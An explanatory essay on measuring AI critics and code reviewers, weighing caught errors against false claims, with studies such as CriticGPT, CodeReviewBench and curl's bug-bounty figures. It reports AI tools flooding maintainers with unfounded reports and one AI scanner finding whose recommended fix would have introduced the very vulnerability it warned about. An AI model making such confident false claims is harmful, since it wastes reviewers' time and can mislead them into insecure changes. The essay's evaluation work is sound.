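Random flagging is also a useful baseline. In another of Dong's studies, Terra read scientific code and flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones. After Dong reworded the task to name the single step under review instead of the whole problem, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Neither result is better on both measures. But flagging a random half of the programs still unflagged after the rewording would raise the rates to about 86% and 68%, so the additional flags under the original wording were only slightly better than random.

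### Extrapolation and uncertainty

Experimenters should compare curves only over the range they have measured. When Dong fitted a formula to Terra's first eight readings, the curve levelled off at 31.5%, only 1.5 points above the measured recall. The eighth reading had added 1.9 points, so a ninth might well have taken recall past 31.5%. Errors that are rarely noticed can make a curve look flatter than it is. An error that each reading has a 2% chance of catching will escape eight readings 85% of the time, though enough readings would eventually catch it. Dong therefore treats the 31.5% as an extrapolation and reports the measured 30.0%.

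Both critics' results also depend on which items were in the test. An experimenter can estimate this uncertainty with a **bootstrap**, which repeatedly draws a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats. For each draw, the experimenter recalculates both critics' catch rates at the chosen false-claim rate and records the difference. The middle 95% of these differences forms a 95% confidence interval. Both critics need to be scored on the same draw because an unusually easy set of items helps both.

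Resampling must keep all readings of a program together, since eight readings of one program are not eight independent tests. Dong resampled whole problems because Haiku had solved each problem twice, and the 110 defective programs came from only 56 problems. Even so, Dong's simulations suggest that intervals for very low rates are too narrow. At a true rate of 3%, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

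The experimenter should also choose the setting on one set of items and test it on another. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, requiring all three judges to accept a proof gave the best overall agreement with the reference labels on the main benchmark, but this lead disappeared in a held-out check. The rule was still more precise than majority voting in that check, at 86% compared with 78%.

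### Two auditors with almost equal false flags

Dong's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Terra comes closest to showing that one critic is better at the same cost in false flags. With four readings each and only blocking findings counted, the results were:

| | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Terra | 21.2% | 11.0% |
| Difference | +11.5 points (2.9 to 21.3) | −0.3 points (−3.8 to 3.4) |

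When Dong gave Terra eight readings and left Astra at four, their recall was similar (a difference of 2.7 points, with an interval from −6.5 to 13.0), but the share of correct programs flagged was 5.3 points lower for Astra. A longer list of complaints would normally raise both recall and the share of correct programs flagged, so greater willingness to flag code is unlikely to explain Astra's lead.

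The comparison was exploratory, and Dong had not matched the false-flag rates, which were close by chance. Terra's figures average all 70 ways of choosing four of its eight readings. Astra had only four readings, so a lucky set would have raised its score. Astra also reviewed Dong's reports on these studies, and Dong warns readers to treat Astra's ranking as self-assessed until a model that took no part has checked it.

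## How many false claims is one more caught error worth?

A critic's curve shows which combinations of catches and false claims are available, but somebody still has to choose one. The choice depends on how much a catch is worth and how much a false claim costs. A critic should add another claim as long as:

`chance of a new catch × value of a catch > chance of being false × cost of a false claim`

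We can measure the value of a catch in false claims. If we would accept up to ten false claims to catch one more error, a catch is worth ten. A claim is then worth including if the value of a catch is higher than the claim's chance of being false divided by its chance of catching a new error.

Each claim by the imaginary critic A has a 15% chance of naming the planted error and a 50% chance of being false. Its seventh claim adds a catch only if the first six all missed, which gives these break-even values:

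```
first claim:    0.5 / 0.15             = 3.3
seventh claim:  0.5 / (0.15 × 0.85^6)  = 8.8
```

So A's first claim pays if a catch is worth more than 3.3 false claims, and its seventh only if a catch is worth more than about 8.8. The same calculation gives the best number of claims for A and for critic B, whose claims have a 20% chance of naming the error and a 40% chance of being false:

| Value of a catch, in false claims | Best length for A | Best length for B |
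|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 11 |
| 100 | 21 | 18 |

Once we decide how many false claims a caught error is worth, we no longer need to compare the two critics at equal length. We can let each write the number of claims that maximizes the value of its catches minus its false claims. Suppose a catch is worth ten false claims. A does best with seven claims, which catch 68% of the errors, for a value of 6.8. Subtracting 3.5 for false claims leaves 3.3. B does best with eight claims, which leave 5.1.

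Real critics should usually stop earlier than the formula suggests, because their later claims tend to be worse. In CRBugBench, when prompted for comprehensive reviews, GPT-5.6 Sol made about 16 extra claims for each additional bug it caught, and Claude Opus 5 made about 290. If only a tenth of Opus 5's extra claims were false, it would still have made about 29 false claims for each additional bug.

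### Work that contains no error

The calculation so far assumes that every item contains an error. On an item without one, another claim cannot catch an error but can still be false. If half of the items contain no error, A's chance of a new catch halves on average while its chance of a false claim stays at least as high, so the break-even values double to 6.7 for the first claim and 17.7 for the seventh. If nine items in ten contain no error, the values rise to 33 and 88.

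Studies that plant an error in every item therefore underestimate how many false claims long lists will produce per error caught in ordinary work, where some items have no errors. A critic that can tell when it has nothing to report avoids many of these extra false claims.

In OpenAI's test on supposedly flawless answers, contractors found a substantial problem in 24% of the answers they reread, or about one in every 4.2. For mostly clean work like this, checking CriticGPT's complaints was worthwhile if finding one such problem was worth more than the effort of rereading about 4.2 answers.

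### The price hidden in a score

Anyone who ranks critics by a combined score has already chosen how many false claims to accept for one more caught error, perhaps without noticing. Under the *F*-beta score, another claim raises the score if its chance of being correct is higher than the current score divided by 1 + β². For a critic that scores 0.5, that threshold is 10% with β = 2 and 40% with β = 0.5. The break-even point is therefore nine false claims per correct one in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

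The choice matters for real tools. *CodeReviewBench* scores AI code reviewers by whether developers act on their suggestions. Among 11 tools, CodeRabbit ranks first with β = 2 and eighth with β = 0.5, while Greptile ranks seventh and second. (Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, funded the study, and two co-authors work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools it evaluates.)

### OpenAI's open question

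McAleese and colleagues write in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that the best balance between hallucinations and bug detection is unclear for their own purpose, which is a system that uses critiques to improve its training data. The ideal experiment would collect a separate set of training data with critiques at each balance, train a model on each set, and compare the results. They considered this too expensive.

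They assumed instead that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better models, but said it might not, because critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings. Random mistakes by raters partly average out over many examples. But if a critic wrongly objects to the same harmless piece of code every time and the raters believe it, training will teach the model to avoid that code. The harm from a false claim then depends on how convincing it is and how often it recurs, and a count of false claims per critique measures neither.

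### Choosing between two programs

McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether critiques improve people's judgements. For difficult competition problems, they sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. A critic wrote one critique of each solution. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code.

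The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect a mismatch in computing effort, since they needed many samples to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but generated only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the resulting bugs.

This weakens the inference that catching more errors leads to better judgements, because the task was closer to ordinary use than the main evaluation. Contractors had no description of the bug, so they had to decide for themselves which complaints to believe, and the critic could also claim to find bugs in the correct solution.

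Suppose critic A reviews both solutions, and a reader who can't check any claims rejects a solution if A alleges any bug in it. If A alleges bugs in both or neither, the reader guesses. With one claim per solution, the reader picks the correct one 57.5% of the time. With six claims, nearly every solution has an alleged bug, and the reader is right only 51% of the time, even though A's catch rate has risen from 15% to 62%. A reader who instead picked the solution with fewer alleged bugs would be right about 70% of the time with six claims.

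The experiment is still only modest evidence against critiques. It used an early critic without Force Sampling Beam Search, and testing a critic that rarely finds the bug doesn't show much about how people would respond to one that does. The researchers thought the same test could be informative with more capable critics.

### What unfounded reports cost curl

The curl project has some real figures on the burden that false claims place on readers. curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. From 2019 to January 2026, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws.

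Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl and still a lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report took up three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours each. About 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the team handled about 19 others for each genuine one. By these estimates, those 19 took between 29 and 228 hours of work in total. Some members of the team might have only three hours a week for curl.

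Stenberg (2026) reported in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15% in previous years to below 5% in 2025, or at least 19 unconfirmed reports for each confirmed one. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, an average of at least $1,150 each. If an hour of the team's time is worth more than about $40, reviewing those 19 reports cost more than the average reward, even at the lowest estimate of review time.

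Some of those 19 may have described ordinary bugs rather than made false claims. Stenberg blamed AI-generated reports, but also worse reports from people and reporters who exaggerated their findings. Over the same year, report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly at comparable open-source programmes such as Ruby, Node and Rails.

Part of the problem was that false reports burdened maintainers more than reporters. A reporter could earn money from a true claim and lost almost nothing from a false one, so it made sense to submit anything with even a small chance of being right. HackerOne, the reporting platform, lowered the reputation of people who sent invalid reports, but they could open new accounts. LWN, a news site about free software, describes other measures Stenberg tried, including a form that required reporters to declare their use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports before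 people stopped admitting they had used AI. If customers compare AI reviewers only by catch rate, developers have a similar incentive to build tools that produce long lists of claims.

The curl team remained overloaded even as the reports it received improved. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote that report quality was higher than ever, but that the team now received more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. Even a true report takes work, because someone has to verify it, write a patch and publish an explanation. The project then announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026.

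The rule therefore needs another term for the time it takes to handle any claim, true or false. That term isn't constant, since a tenth report in a week may be a much greater burden than the first if the team has no time left.

### Do readers stop paying attention?

False claims may also make readers overlook true ones. Suppose each additional claim makes a reader 10% less likely to act on any given claim. A's catch rate keeps rising with length, but the share of errors that the reader acts on peaks at 37% with six claims. A seventh claim lowers that share, even if false claims do no other harm. The 10% is invented, and the best length depends heavily on it.

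*CodeReviewBench* has some indirect evidence. It measured engagement for 15 review tools, defined as the share of code changes on which a person did something after the tool's review. Tools with higher engagement tended to have higher F1 scores, with a correlation of 0.63 (p = 0.011). With only 15 tools, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.17 to 0.86.

Engagement ranged from about 32% to 61%, and the paper attributes the differences mainly to how teams use the tools. The tools at the low end typically run inside automated pipelines, where fewer people respond. Another possible explanation is that developers ignore tools that waste their time.

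The researchers call the two measures independent because engagement comes from GitHub activity and F1 from a language model's judgements. But the model judges whether the same developers acted on the suggestions, so a team that responds to everything could raise both measures without the tool being any better. F1 also depends on missed problems, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of false claims.

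More than half of the roughly 518,000 merged code changes in the data showed no human activity after the tool's review. We can't tell whether the developers found those reviews useless or never read them. To measure fatigue directly, an experimenter could randomly assign reviewers to see two, six or twelve AI comments on the same code. One comment would always name a planted bug, and the experimenter would record how often reviewers fixed it. Repeating this over several weeks would show whether reviewers who had seen more false claims became less likely to fix the planted bugs.

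### When a long list is worth reading

The case for high recall is just as strong when a missed error does serious harm. An attacker needs only one flaw that a security audit missed. Stenberg closed the bounty because of bad reports, but he also warns that projects that don't use AI code analysers give attackers time to find the flaws first. Over eight to ten months, such tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more of their findings were vulnerabilities.

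A single catch can also be worth far more than the average one. In autumn 2026, the curl team moved a release up to 14 October after one report revealed a rather significant flaw. The team plans to fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities in the same release.

A short, accurate list can miss a lot. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl's code and sent the team a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team agreed with one. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives, so Stenberg presumed that the scan had a high threshold for certainty. By 12 June, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the team had eighteen vulnerabilities to announce with the next release, only one of which came from that scan. Most of the others were probably already in the code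 at the time of the scan. A lower threshold might have found more of them, but we don't know how many false claims would have come with them.

Long lists also look better if lesser findings have some value. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) sorted 45 findings from an AI scanner. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. Only 11% were vulnerabilities, but 91% pointed to something that needed fixing. If the team had counted each ordinary bug as a false claim, it would have greatly overestimated the effort wasted on reading the list.

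The completely wrong finding, however, got a security problem backwards, and the recommended fix would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about. A maintainer who knew the code less well might have accepted the fix. High recall is therefore safest when readers can check claims reliably as well as quickly.

The time it takes to check a claim varies a lot, even within one project. When an AI reviewer comments on a proposed change to curl, the developers already have the code in mind, and Stenberg says they can easily dismiss a wrong comment. Most of the comments are worth addressing. A report from a stranger about an obscure part of the code can take hours to check.

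Automatic checks can further reduce the burden of false claims. Stenberg says that poor AI-written code changes have not been a problem for curl, because about 200 automated jobs test every proposed change and nobody needs to look at a change until it passes. A similar rule could require critics to submit a test that fails if the alleged bug is real. If running these tests removed nine in ten of critic A's false claims and kept all the true ones, its seventh claim would be worth including once a catch was worth more than 0.9 false claims instead of 8.8, not counting the resources needed to run the tests.

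This filtering works only for claims that a program can test. A complaint that a function is hard to understand, or that an experiment can't support its conclusion, still needs a human reader. Filtering can also discard a true claim when the critic can't write a test that triggers the flaw.
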